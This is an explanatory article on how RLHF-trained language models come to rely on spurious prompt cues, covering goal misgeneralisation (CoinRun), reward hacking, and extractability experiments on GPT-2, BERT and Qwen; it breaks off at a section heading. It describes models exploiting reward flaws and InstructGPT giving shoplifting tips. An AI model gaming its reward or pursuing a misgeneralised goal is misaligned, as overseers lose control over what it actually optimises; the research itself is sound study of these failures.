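# Spurious features in RLHF: how a fine-tuned language model comes to rely on cues its reward never depended on

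## Why a correct reward can leave the choice of feature open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model according to people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it because much of what people want from a response, such as tact or a readable layout, is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists it alongside supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers.

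A model trained with RLHF can earn full reward by responding to the wrong feature of its prompts, even when the reward is correct. The training prompts may contain a prefix, tag or punctuation mark that happens to accompany the property the reward depends on. If the two always occur together, a model that responds to this cue earns the same reward as one that responds to the property.

### The RLHF pipeline

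Training starts from a pre-trained model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers usually fine-tune this model on example responses first, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Then people compare responses to the same prompt. In the early experiments of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they picked the best of four. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. OpenAI's researchers built the reward model for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, from the fine-tuned language model itself, with the final layer removed (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

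In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The language model in this role is called the *policy*, a rule that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over responses. Two common algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), raise the probability of responses that score better than expected. PPO trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the expected score, while GRPO estimates it from several responses sampled for the same prompt, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

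A reward model has errors, and a policy that maximises its score and nothing else may end up exploiting them. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, whose measure of the difference between two distributions it uses). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the full objective, which the training maximises:

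E[ r(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y a response that the policy π generates, r the reward, π_ref the starting model, and β a number that sets how strict the penalty is. In practice, the reward comes once, at the end of the response, while the penalty applies at each token. The penalty for a token is β times the difference between the policy's log-probability for that token and the starting model's.

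The average E is taken over *training* prompts, so the objective does not depend on what the policy would do on any other prompt.

### Target and spurious features

Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions from the public. The right response includes advice to see a doctor if the question is medical, and leaves it out otherwise. All the medical questions in the training set came through a clinic's website, which puts the tag "[clinic]" in front of whatever people type.

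The medical content is the *target feature*, t. It determines which behaviour earns the reward. The tag is a *spurious feature*, s: it accompanies the target in training and has no bearing on the reward. These definitions come from Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, who adapted them from work on supervised fine-tuning and tested them on GPT-2, a small and by now very old language model. They write the reward for a prompt x and a response y in a general form:

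R(x, y) = R₀(x, y) if t(x) = 0

R(x, y) = R₁(x, y) if t(x) = 1

In the example, R₁ scores responses to medical questions and R₀ scores responses to all other questions. The formula does not include s, so anyone who inspected the reward for a preference for "[clinic]" would correctly find none.

Two features, each present or absent, make four kinds of prompt. A medical question with the tag has *both* features, and a question about train times without the tag has *neither*. A parking question sent through the clinic's website is *s-only*, because it has the tag but no medical content. A medical question sent another way has no tag, so it is *t-only*. Cruz and colleagues built their training sets from "both", "neither" and s-only prompts, and kept t-only prompts for testing. They call the share of s-only prompts in training, p, the evidence against the spurious feature. They divided the rest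 of the training set equally between "both" and "neither".

### Two policies with the same score

Suppose the right behaviour earns 1 and the wrong behaviour earns 0. One policy, the target-follower, gives the medical advice whenever the question is medical, and another, the tag-follower, gives it whenever the tag is present. If p = 0, every training prompt has both features or neither, so the two policies respond alike to all of them and each earns 1.00. They respond differently only to prompts with one feature but not the other, which training never contained. When someone asks about parking through the clinic's website, the tag-follower recommends a doctor and earns 0, while the target-follower earns 1. The scores are the same on a medical question without the tag, but the tag-follower's error is more serious there because it leaves out advice that somebody needs.

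The two policies are not the only candidates. A policy might require both features before it gives the advice, or accept either.

| Policy gives the advice when | "both" | "neither" | s-only | t-only | Training reward, p = 0 | Training reward, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the question is medical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the tag is present | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| both hold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
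| either holds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With p = 0.05, the tag-follower fails on one training prompt in twenty and earns 0.95. In a batch of 256 prompts, only about 13 would provide evidence against the tag. In general, the tag-follower earns 1 − p, so it can gain at most p by dropping the tag. The policy in the third row, which requires both features, is arguably a worse problem because it earns full reward at every value of p, as long as training contains no t-only prompts. Adding s-only prompts can therefore stop the policy from treating the tag as sufficient but still leave it treating the tag as necessary.

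The KL penalty does not break the tie at p = 0, at least in this idealised case. It compares the policy with the starting model on training prompts, where the target-follower and the tag-follower produce the same responses and so incur the same penalty.

Something other than the objective must therefore determine which feature the model relies on. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters can do equally well on the training data but differ on new data, and that which one training reaches depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters. One candidate for the relevant bias is extractability, meaning how easily the model can detect a feature in its input before fine-tuning.

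A simple mathematical model shows more precisely how a tie can break. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has weight wᵢ and average training reward rᵢ, and training can change only the weights. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers (logits) into positive shares that sum to one. Gradient ascent on the average reward moves the logit of policy i at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the mixture's average reward.

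This applies to the target-follower and the tag-follower at p = 0, alongside a third policy that does worse, such as one that gives the advice at random. Both followers get more reward than the average, so both gain weight and the random policy loses it. But the rate at which a policy's logit changes is also proportional to its weight wᵢ, so if the tag-follower starts with a weight of 0.2 and the target-follower with 0.1, the tag-follower's logit rises twice as fast. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two policies tie for the highest reward, the ratio of the initially likelier one's weight to the other's increases throughout training.

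When p is above 0 and the mixture contains only the two followers, the gap between their logits shifts in the target-follower's favour under the same equation, at a rate of 2p times the product of their weights. The correct policy eventually dominates, but this takes ten times as long at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.5, and a real training run may end before then. Real networks also do more than reweight a fixed set of policies, so the equation is useful for thinking about the problem but not for predicting how many steps a given run would take.

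### Four situations that look alike

In the example so far, the reward does not depend on the cue. Writers on spurious features often discuss this case together with three others, but each of the four needs a different explanation.

A learned reward can absorb a cue that people did not care about. The formula the policy trains against then does contain s, because the reward model picked it up from the human comparisons. In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues found that rewards learned from preferences in three robotics-style tasks (reaching, feeding a person, scratching an itch) were highly sensitive to spurious features and to increases in the reward model's capacity. The problem can arise even without labelling errors. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theoretical result in which preferences depend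 only on "core" features of the response, yet training still puts weight on spurious ones. This can happen because the preferred responses have more of the spurious feature on average, for instance because they tend to be longer, or because differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in a core feature and so partly predict the preference. Both are properties of the distribution the comparisons come from, so collecting more comparisons from the same distribution does not remove them. The derivation assumes a policy that scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, which a large language model does only approximately.

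Developers sometimes reward a behavior in one condition and then find it in others. In the documented production case, a reward for one ChatGPT personality also affected the rest. The reward may do what its designers wanted where they applied it, but why the effect spread to the other personalities is an open question.

Finally, the reward may carry no information, as when a random number generator produces it. In the mixture model above, every policy then has the same average reward, so rᵢ = r̄ and the mixture doesn't change. If training on random rewards still shifts a real model in a consistent direction, that direction must come from the algorithm or the model's existing tendencies.

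The word "amplifies" is ambiguous in all four cases. When researchers say that training amplifies a feature, they may mean that a cue in the *prompt*, such as the clinic's tag, has gained more control over what the model does, or that a habit in the *response*, such as writing long answers, has become more frequent. They can detect the first by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the cue, and the second by counting how often the habit occurs.

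An experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows both a habit becoming more frequent and a model coming to rely on a cue in the prompt. They put the tag "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of the same multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 1,500 example responses by two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under tag A and refuses under tag B, and Bob does the reverse. Each starts by giving their name. After fine-tuning, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, and its accuracy was 0.40 under either tag. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on tag-A questions only, with a reward for correct answers and none for the name. The "I am Alice" opening went from about half of the responses to nearly all of them. Accuracy rose to 0.63 under tag A and fell to zero under tag B, so whether the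 model answered at all now depended on the tag.

The researchers installed both characters on purpose, so the result provides little evidence about how often something similar arises on its own. It does show that reward in one condition can severely degrade behaviour in another with identical questions.

### CoinRun

The standard example of an agent learning the wrong goal from a correct reward comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a platform video game with automatically generated levels. The player starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles, and the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random reachable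 places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In the vocabulary above, the coin is the target, the right-hand end is the spurious feature, and training had p = 0. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the training and found that the agent picked up the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels. A script that moves and jumps rightwards at random got it in 55.50%, just by bumping into it. The difference might come entirely from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, rather than from any attempt to reach the coin.

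When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the tests, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues report that more varied training levels in the same game prevented the failure. The effect at 2% is striking because an agent that always ran right would have lost only about 1% of its training reward, assuming it still hit roughly half of the displaced coins.

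Sometimes a small amount of counter-evidence is not enough. In a maze game from the same paper, the agent had to find a piece of cheese, which in training was always in the top right corner. When the researchers enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, performance improved, but the agent kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large.

Saying that the CoinRun agent "learned to go right" is a simplification, because two parts of the agent came to rely on different wrong features even though they were trained on the same rewards. The level ends at a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just moving right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, gave its highest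 estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to those estimates.

It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will come to rely on. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, and thus colour over shape, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape generally guided their choices among new objects more than colour did. Preferences from a first round of training also survived a second round with a different goal. These are game-playing networks that see pixels, so how they rank colour and shape has no direct bearing on prefixes and punctuation. The finding that carries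 over is that, even when the reward is correct, the feature a model relies on depends on the model, its training history and the details of the task.

### Goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking

Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, although the training reward was correct. People often confuse it with *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two in a footnote by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. A high score means the reward was at fault, while a low score means the reward was fine and the model learned something else. An agent that runs past the coin gets no points, and a boilerplate recommendation to see a doctor, attached to an answer about parking,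 likewise earns 0 from the reward in the example.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports a formal definition under which a proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some policy strictly above another that is strictly better by the true reward. At p = 0, the tag-follower and the target-follower earn the same reward in training, so the reward is not hackable with respect to these two policies. Shah and colleagues describe the difference between a hackable reward and this case as one between incorrect feedback and underspecified feedback.

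Shah and colleagues use "goal" broadly enough to cover a habit of responding to a tag. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not anything inside the model represents that goal. They also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation, a condition that matters more for language models. A model that could not recognise a medical question without the tag, even after a little further tuning, would lack that ability, so its failure would not count as goal misgeneralisation.

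When a reward model has learned a spurious cue, the result can involve both reward hacking and misgeneralisation. A policy that writes longer responses because the reward model favours length is hacking its reward, and it scores well. But in the setting of Moya and colleagues, the human preferences were correct and the reward model learned the wrong feature from them, so the misgeneralisation happened one stage earlier, when the reward model was trained. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes more generally that a badly specified goal and a badly generalised one can occur together.

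It can be impossible to tell whether a deployed model has misgeneralised from a correct reward or done what a flawed reward favoured. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT gave detailed tips. Shah and colleagues suspect that it had trained mostly on innocuous questions, where "be informative" and "be informative unless this does harm" earn the same reward. That would be goal misgeneralisation. However, OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may well have preferred the tips, and the reward would then have favoured giving them. When Shah and colleagues asked one of InstructGPT's creators, he or she guessed that the labellers had disagreed and that the rewards on such questions were noisy. Shah and colleagues list the case as a "possible example" of goal misgeneralisation.

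## Supervised fine-tuning: which of two features a model adopts

The idea that models favour the more extractable of two features comes from research on supervised fine-tuning, where the training signal is a correct label instead of a reward. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on number sequences and English grammar. Cruz and colleagues later kept most of the design but replaced the label with a reward.

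Researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict whether one sentence implies another. It predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This rule gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples with that kind of overlap. Yet BERT's internal representations (the lists of numbers it computes for each word) seemed to contain the information it needed to do better. Other researchers had trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's representations, and it identified who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy.

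*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) reports that fine-tuned BERT got only 38.9% right on pairs where the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, averaged over five training runs that differed widely. On pairs where the second sentence also kept the word order of the first, it got 6.5%. Counterexamples were rare in training. Mendelson and Belinkov counted only about 9,000 pairs with the overlap among the roughly 430,000 in the dataset, so the counterexamples, a tenth of those, made up well under 1% of the data.

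Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities predict whether a model will use a feature: how extractable the target feature is compared with the spurious feature, and the evidence against the spurious feature, which is the p of the previous section with labels in place of rewards. They measured reliance on the spurious feature by the *s-only error*, the share of s-only test examples that the model gets wrong. They varied the number of s-only examples in training and left out t-only examples, partly because real datasets tend to contain crude cues, and partly because people usually try to correct a model by adding examples where the cue misleads.

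### Measuring extractability in bits

A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of extractability, because a probe with enough training data can learn almost anything. Voita and Titov (2020) showed this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, using the language model ELMo. They trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's lowest layer, and another to predict a tag assigned to each word at random. The first probe was 93.7% accurate and the second 96.3%, so judging by accuracy alone, the layer would seem to encode the random tags better than parts of speech.

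Their alternative, minimum description length (MDL), counts how many bits it takes to communicate the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of sentences, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of q, she can send that label in −log₂ q bits. That is 1 bit if q = 0.5, 0.15 bits if q = 0.9, and 6.6 bits if the classifier is confidently wrong, with q = 0.01.

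Alice and Bob don't have a trained classifier at the start, so they build one as they go:

1. Alice sends the labels for a small first block without a classifier. With two possible labels, each costs 1 bit.
2. Alice and Bob both train a classifier on that block. They use the same method and the same random starting values, so their classifiers are identical.
3. Alice uses the classifier to encode the labels of the next block.
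4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until no labels remain.

With K possible labels and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their inputs)

where θᵢ stands for the classifier's parameters after training on the first tᵢ examples. In practice nobody sends anything. Voita and Titov train the classifier on 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, then 0.4%, roughly doubling each time, and add up its losses on the blocks that follow.

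The total code length is also the area under a graph of average code length per label against the number of labels sent. Each block is a rectangle whose width is the number of labels in the block and whose height is their average code length. If the classifier learns a feature from a few examples, the curve drops early and the area under it is small.

Here is an invented example with 800 labels. For simplicity, assume the classifier gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

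| Labels sent | Trained on | Easy feature: probability | Easy feature: bits | Hard feature: probability | Hard feature: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.97 | 9 | 0.60 | 147 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.99 | 6 | 0.80 | 129 |
| Total | | | 130 | | 476 |

After training on all 800 labels, the classifier might reach 99% accuracy on both features, but the hard one has required more than three times as many bits. If the easy feature is the spurious one and the hard feature is the target, the relative MDL, MDL(s)/MDL(t), is 130/476, or about 0.27. If their roles are swapped, it is about 3.7.

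In the ELMo test, the description length was 173,000 bits for the parts of speech and 302,000 for the random tags, so the parts of speech had the shorter description, as they should. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of the designs, while MDL ranked them correctly for all ten.

Lovering and colleagues made one change to standard probing: they let training adjust the whole network while they measured MDL, instead of keeping the representations fixed. Their measurement therefore reflects how quickly the model can learn to detect a feature, not just how plainly the feature is already represented. This arguably makes it better for predicting fine-tuning, which also adjusts the whole network.

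### The digit experiment

The first experiment used artificial data, which allowed full control over both features. Each example was a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, and the experiment compared it with four target features.

| Target feature | Present when | MDL(t), thousands of bits | Relative MDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains-1 | the sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | about 1.3 |
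| prefix-dupl | the first two numbers are equal | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| adj-dupl | any two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| first-last | the first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.001 |

The model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Lovering and colleagues trained it on 200,000 sequences. At first, half of the sequences contained both a 2 and the target feature, and half contained neither. In further runs, they replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the sequences with s-only ones, which contained a 2 but not the target feature.

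With contains-1 as the target, the errors vanished once 200 of the 200,000 training sequences (0.1%) were s-only. With first-last, the network kept using the 2 to predict the target even when a large share of the training data contradicted that link. Researchers later reused the same digit features with PPO.

The s-only error is only a partial measure of what the networks learned. Networks trained on the harder targets eventually did well on "both" sequences but not on t-only ones. A network would produce this pattern if it required both features before answering "yes", like the policy in the clinic example that gave the advice only to tagged medical questions.

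The relative MDLs in this experiment are also cruder than they look. Sending 200,000 labels without a classifier would take 200,000 bits, but the MDL for first-last is nearly twice that. Lovering and colleagues explain that the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident mistakes on the next ones, so a very low relative MDL may partly reflect how badly this network overfits. Three of the four ratios are almost the same, so the experiment in effect compares one easy target with three hard ones and can't show that the need for evidence rises *smoothly* as a target gets harder to extract.

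### The grammar experiment

The second experiment covers more of the range. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned models to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, using sentences generated from templates. The target feature was always whether the sentence obeyed a particular rule, and the spurious feature was an easier one to spot that usually appeared in grammatical sentences.

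One of the rules was subject-verb agreement. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical, but changing "wound" to "wounds" makes it ungrammatical. The spurious feature here is that the noun just before the verb ("lawyer") is singular. Both sentences have this feature, so the ungrammatical one is an s-only example. Another rule concerned words like "ever", which need a negation or something similar in the right place. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, even though it contains "not". The third rule determined when a verb can go without its object, as in "I know what you recognized" but not "I know that you recognized". Other spurious features included the sentence's length, its tense and the presence of particular words.

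The templates produced 20 datasets. For each, the researchers began with 2,000 sentences, introduced s-only sentences at rates from 0 to 50%, and fine-tuned each of five models three times at every rate. BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT), T5 and GPT-2 were pre-trained transformers. The fifth model was an LSTM that started from GloVe's ready-made word representations. For each dataset and model, the researchers recorded the lowest s-only rate at which the model's F-score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, exceeded 0.99.

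Lovering and colleagues then compared this required rate with the relative MDL using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the datasets rank in the same order on both measures and −1 if the orders are opposite. In a summary of the work, they also correlated relative MDL with the average F-score across all rates.

| Model | Relative MDL and evidence needed | Relative MDL and average F-score |
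|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| LSTM with GloVe | −0.58 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |

The hypothesis predicts the negative signs in the first column. A higher relative MDL means the target is easier to extract relative to the spurious feature, and the model then needs less evidence before it stops relying on the spurious one. The signs in the second column are positive because a target that is easier to extract leads to a higher score.

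The relationship looks stronger or weaker depending on the measure. GPT-2 has the weakest correlation in the first column, but in the second it comes close to BERT. The required rate is a coarse measure because it can take only seven values, and the lowest of these correspond to very few sentences (0.1% of 2,000 is two). The LSTM's numbers mean little on either measure because it could learn the target feature in only 11 of the 20 datasets, even when no spurious feature competed with it.

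BERT and T5, by contrast, scored above 99% on every target feature in isolation, so they were capable of learning the rule even when they relied on the spurious feature instead. Lovering and colleagues conclude that an easy feature can keep a model from adopting a harder one it would otherwise have learned.

The result at p = 0 is the most relevant to reinforcement learning. When the target feature was clearly the easier one to extract, the models followed it even though nothing in the training data favored it. Whether a perfect correlation in the training data is harmful therefore depends on which of the two features the model can detect more readily.

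The grammar experiment's test sets, however, contained only "both", "neither" and s-only sentences, because the researchers found it hard to generate sentences with the target feature alone. A model that requires both features would score perfectly on these sets, so a model that passes the 0.99 mark may still treat the spurious feature as necessary.

### Does extractability cause the preference?

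Lovering and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that a feature's extractability causes a model to adopt it. Some other property, such as always appearing at the same position in the sentence, could make a feature both easy to extract and more likely to be adopted during fine-tuning. They suggest testing this by training the model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, that makes one feature more extractable, and then checking whether the model needs less evidence to adopt that feature.

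The grammar results also involve a circularity. To measure MDL(t) without t-only sentences, the researchers trained a classifier to separate "both" sentences from s-only ones. The fine-tuned model has to learn the same distinction from the s-only sentences in its training data, so if the classifier needs many examples to learn it, it's not surprising that the fine-tuned model does too. On the digit data, the researchers could also measure MDL(t) directly, by separating t-only sequences from "neither" sequences. The two methods put the four targets in the same order, but for first-last they gave different values, 398,000 and 607,000 bits.

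The circularity can't account for most of the correlation, however, because the target's own extractability turned out to be a weak predictor. This is clearest in a version of the analysis that replaces MDL with a similar measure, the area under the validation loss curve:

| Model | Target alone | Spurious feature alone | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.49 | −0.53 | −0.81 |
| BERT | 0.47 | −0.62 | −0.64 |
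| GPT-2 | 0.10 | −0.47 | −0.56 |
| RoBERTa | 0.04 | −0.72 | −0.72 |

For BERT and RoBERTa, the ratio between the two features predicts the evidence needed barely better than the spurious feature alone, so how easily the model could detect the spurious feature mattered most. This may be an accident of the design. The 20 datasets rest on only three grammatical rules, so the target features may have varied less than the spurious ones. The ratio clearly improves the prediction only for T5.

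Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, agree that probing should measure inductive bias, but object to how researchers usually do it. A probing result depends on the probe as well as the representation, so a single fixed probe can mislead. For each representation, their method picks from a family of probes the one that makes the labels most probable, averaged over the probe's possible parameter settings. This average penalises probes too simple to fit the labels and probes so flexible that they could fit anything. The best probe design varied by task, and even linear probes sometimes overfitted. When each representation had its best probe, fastText, a much simpler set of word representations, beat BERT on all the word-level tasks in Turkish.

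The objection applies less to Lovering and colleagues than to most probing work, since they compare two features within one model and their "probe" is the same kind of network that they fine-tune. But they fixed its settings in advance, and the overfitting in the digit experiment is the sort of problem that Immer and colleagues warn about. Immer and colleagues also point out that their approach doesn't require anyone to decide which features are spurious. For someone training a real model, the bigger limitation of relative MDL may be that it can be computed only for a cue that somebody has already thought of.

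The ease of extracting a feature also doesn't show that the model uses it. Mendelson and Belinkov probed for crude cues in models fine-tuned with several "debiasing" methods, which train a weak model to pick up the cue and then make the main model concentrate on examples where the cue doesn't help. In the most striking case, accuracy on the misleading pairs with preserved word order rose from 6.5% to 57.6%, so the model was relying on the cue much less. But the cue had become easier to extract, with the probe needing about 21% of the bits required without a classifier, down from about 31% for the ordinary model. In six of seven combinations of cue and dataset, models with less biased predictions tended to have a more extractable cue, although each correlation rests on only six to eight models.

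This doesn't contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability before fine-tuning to predict its effect, whereas Mendelson and Belinkov measured it afterwards. Their finding means that probing a fine-tuned model for a cue such as "[clinic]" can't show whether the cue affects its responses. That requires testing the model on prompts where the cue is present without the target, or the target without the cue.

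### Newer models

A more recent set of experiments again tested which of two features a model adopts, this time on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from 2025, and with far more features. The work is informal, and AI agents carried out most of it under human direction. The experimenter gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right, but thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

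The experiments used 37 yes-or-no features of a passage, such as whether it is in Spanish, is in capitals or contains a false claim. For each of 663 pairs of features, the model learned to sort passages into two classes, and every training passage had both features or neither. In one case, one class was Spanish computer code and the other was English prose. The test passages then had one feature without the other, and the model sorted Spanish prose and English code by language.

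A single number per feature, its "strength", predicted most of these contests, much as chess ratings predict games. When each pair was left out in turn, strengths estimated from the remaining pairs predicted its winner 92.4% of the time. The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmful advice and agreeing with a user's false claim were among the weakest. The ranking was similar in four other models with up to 32 billion parameters (correlations of 0.82 to 0.92), but harmfulness was noticeably stronger in a 27-billion-parameter model.

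These strengths come from the outcomes of the contests themselves, so they don't measure extractability. The closest measure of extractability in the experiments is how much a feature changes the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. This change had a correlation with strength of 0.63 when averaged over the whole passage and 0.85 at the last token before the model's answer. The average underestimated many short planted cues, such as a random string of characters inserted once. Cues in prompts are often of this kind, so a crude measure of prominence could easily miss one that the model will come to rely on.

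A single number for each feature's strength is not always enough to predict which feature a model adopts, because the result can also depend on how the features are paired. When confident passages were cheerful and hedged ones were sad, the model learned to sort by mood, but when the pairing was reversed, it learned to sort by confidence. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of training runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost everything.

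The experiments also cast some doubt on p as a measure of evidence. When the training data included passages that contradicted the stronger feature, the number of those passages mattered, not their share of the data. If this holds generally, the same p can mean very different amounts of evidence. An s-only rate of 0.1% meant 200 examples in the digit experiment and two in the grammar experiment.

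Another test resembles adding many s-only examples and then checking the t-only ones. The experimenter added a full set of passages with one of the two missing combinations of features, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested the model on the other combination. The model learned to sort that other combination correctly in 69% of the pairs. It consistently failed when one feature was much stronger than the other, mostly in cases where the weaker feature was a behaviour such as lying. The experiments included no reinforcement learning, but they did include some preference tuning, which favoured the same features as supervised fine-tuning on the pairs tested.

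## Controlled sentiment: GPT-2 trained with prefixes, symbols and whitespace

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on the correct answer to every example, while in reinforcement learning it gets only a score for the response it wrote. If it almost never writes negative text after a certain kind of prompt, it has little chance to learn that negative text would have scored better. The supervised results might therefore not carry over to reinforcement learning.

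Cruz and colleagues trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue film reviews. They tested two hypotheses adapted from Lovering and colleagues. The *extractability hypothesis* is that the trained policy relies more on features that the model could extract more easily before training. The *evidence hypothesis* is that the policy is more likely to rely on a feature the more the training prompts support it, and less likely the more they count against it.

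### The task and the reward

Each prompt is the opening of a review from the film website IMDb, usually with a cue in front of it. GPT-2 continues the review. If the target feature is present in the prompt, positive text earns a high reward, and if it is absent, negative text does:

R(x, y) = M(x + y) if t(x) = 1

R(x, y) = −M(x + y) if t(x) = 0

Here x + y is the prompt and the continuation joined into one text, and M is a classifier's score for how positive that text is. Cruz and colleagues rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that writes clearly positive or negative text for the right prompts gets close to 1, one that does the opposite gets close to 0, and one that writes text with sentiment unrelated to the prompt gets about 0.5.

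The classifier is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. Its accuracy is 92.8%, according to its Hugging Face model card (*distilbert-imdb*). The researchers know from how they built the prompt whether the target feature is present, and they flip the sign of the score accordingly, so the classifier plays no part in detecting that feature. Although the reward comes from a learned model, that model therefore cannot confuse the target with the spurious feature, as a reward model trained on human comparisons might.

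The original GPT-2 tends to write positive text, so Cruz and colleagues started from a copy that had already trained on IMDb reviews. Much of their setup matches a public Hugging Face tutorial, *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, which uses the same two models and rewards positive text after every prompt. In the tutorial's sample of 16 prompts, the average classifier score rose from 0.16 to 1.69 during training, on a scale where "this movie was really good!!" scores 2.56 and the same sentence with "bad" in place of "good" scores −2.73. An earlier GPT-2 model on Hugging Face had also learned to vary the sentiment with a tag in the prompt, such as "[negative]" or "[positive]". Cruz and colleagues added a second cue that accompanies the target but does not affect which sentiment earns the reward.

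The training set had 24,576 prompts of 16 tokens each, and the model wrote 48 tokens after each one. It trained on 200 batches of 256 prompts, or 51,200 in total, so a typical prompt came up about twice. The coefficient β of the KL penalty started at 0.2. In this kind of setup, the software adjusts β during training to keep the model at a chosen distance from its starting point, as Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* explains.

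Here is how the training set divides at each value of p, the share of s-only prompts.

| p | s-only prompts | "both" prompts | "neither" prompts | Share of prompts that call for negative text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12,288 | 12,288 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 246 | 12,165 | 12,165 | 50.5% |
| 0.05 | 1,229 | 11,674 | 11,674 | 52.5% |
| 0.2 | 4,915 | 9,830 | 9,830 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12,288 | 6,144 | 6,144 | 75% |

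The last column matters for one of the results because raising p adds evidence against the spurious feature but also makes negative text the right response more often.

### Ratings and the word "review"

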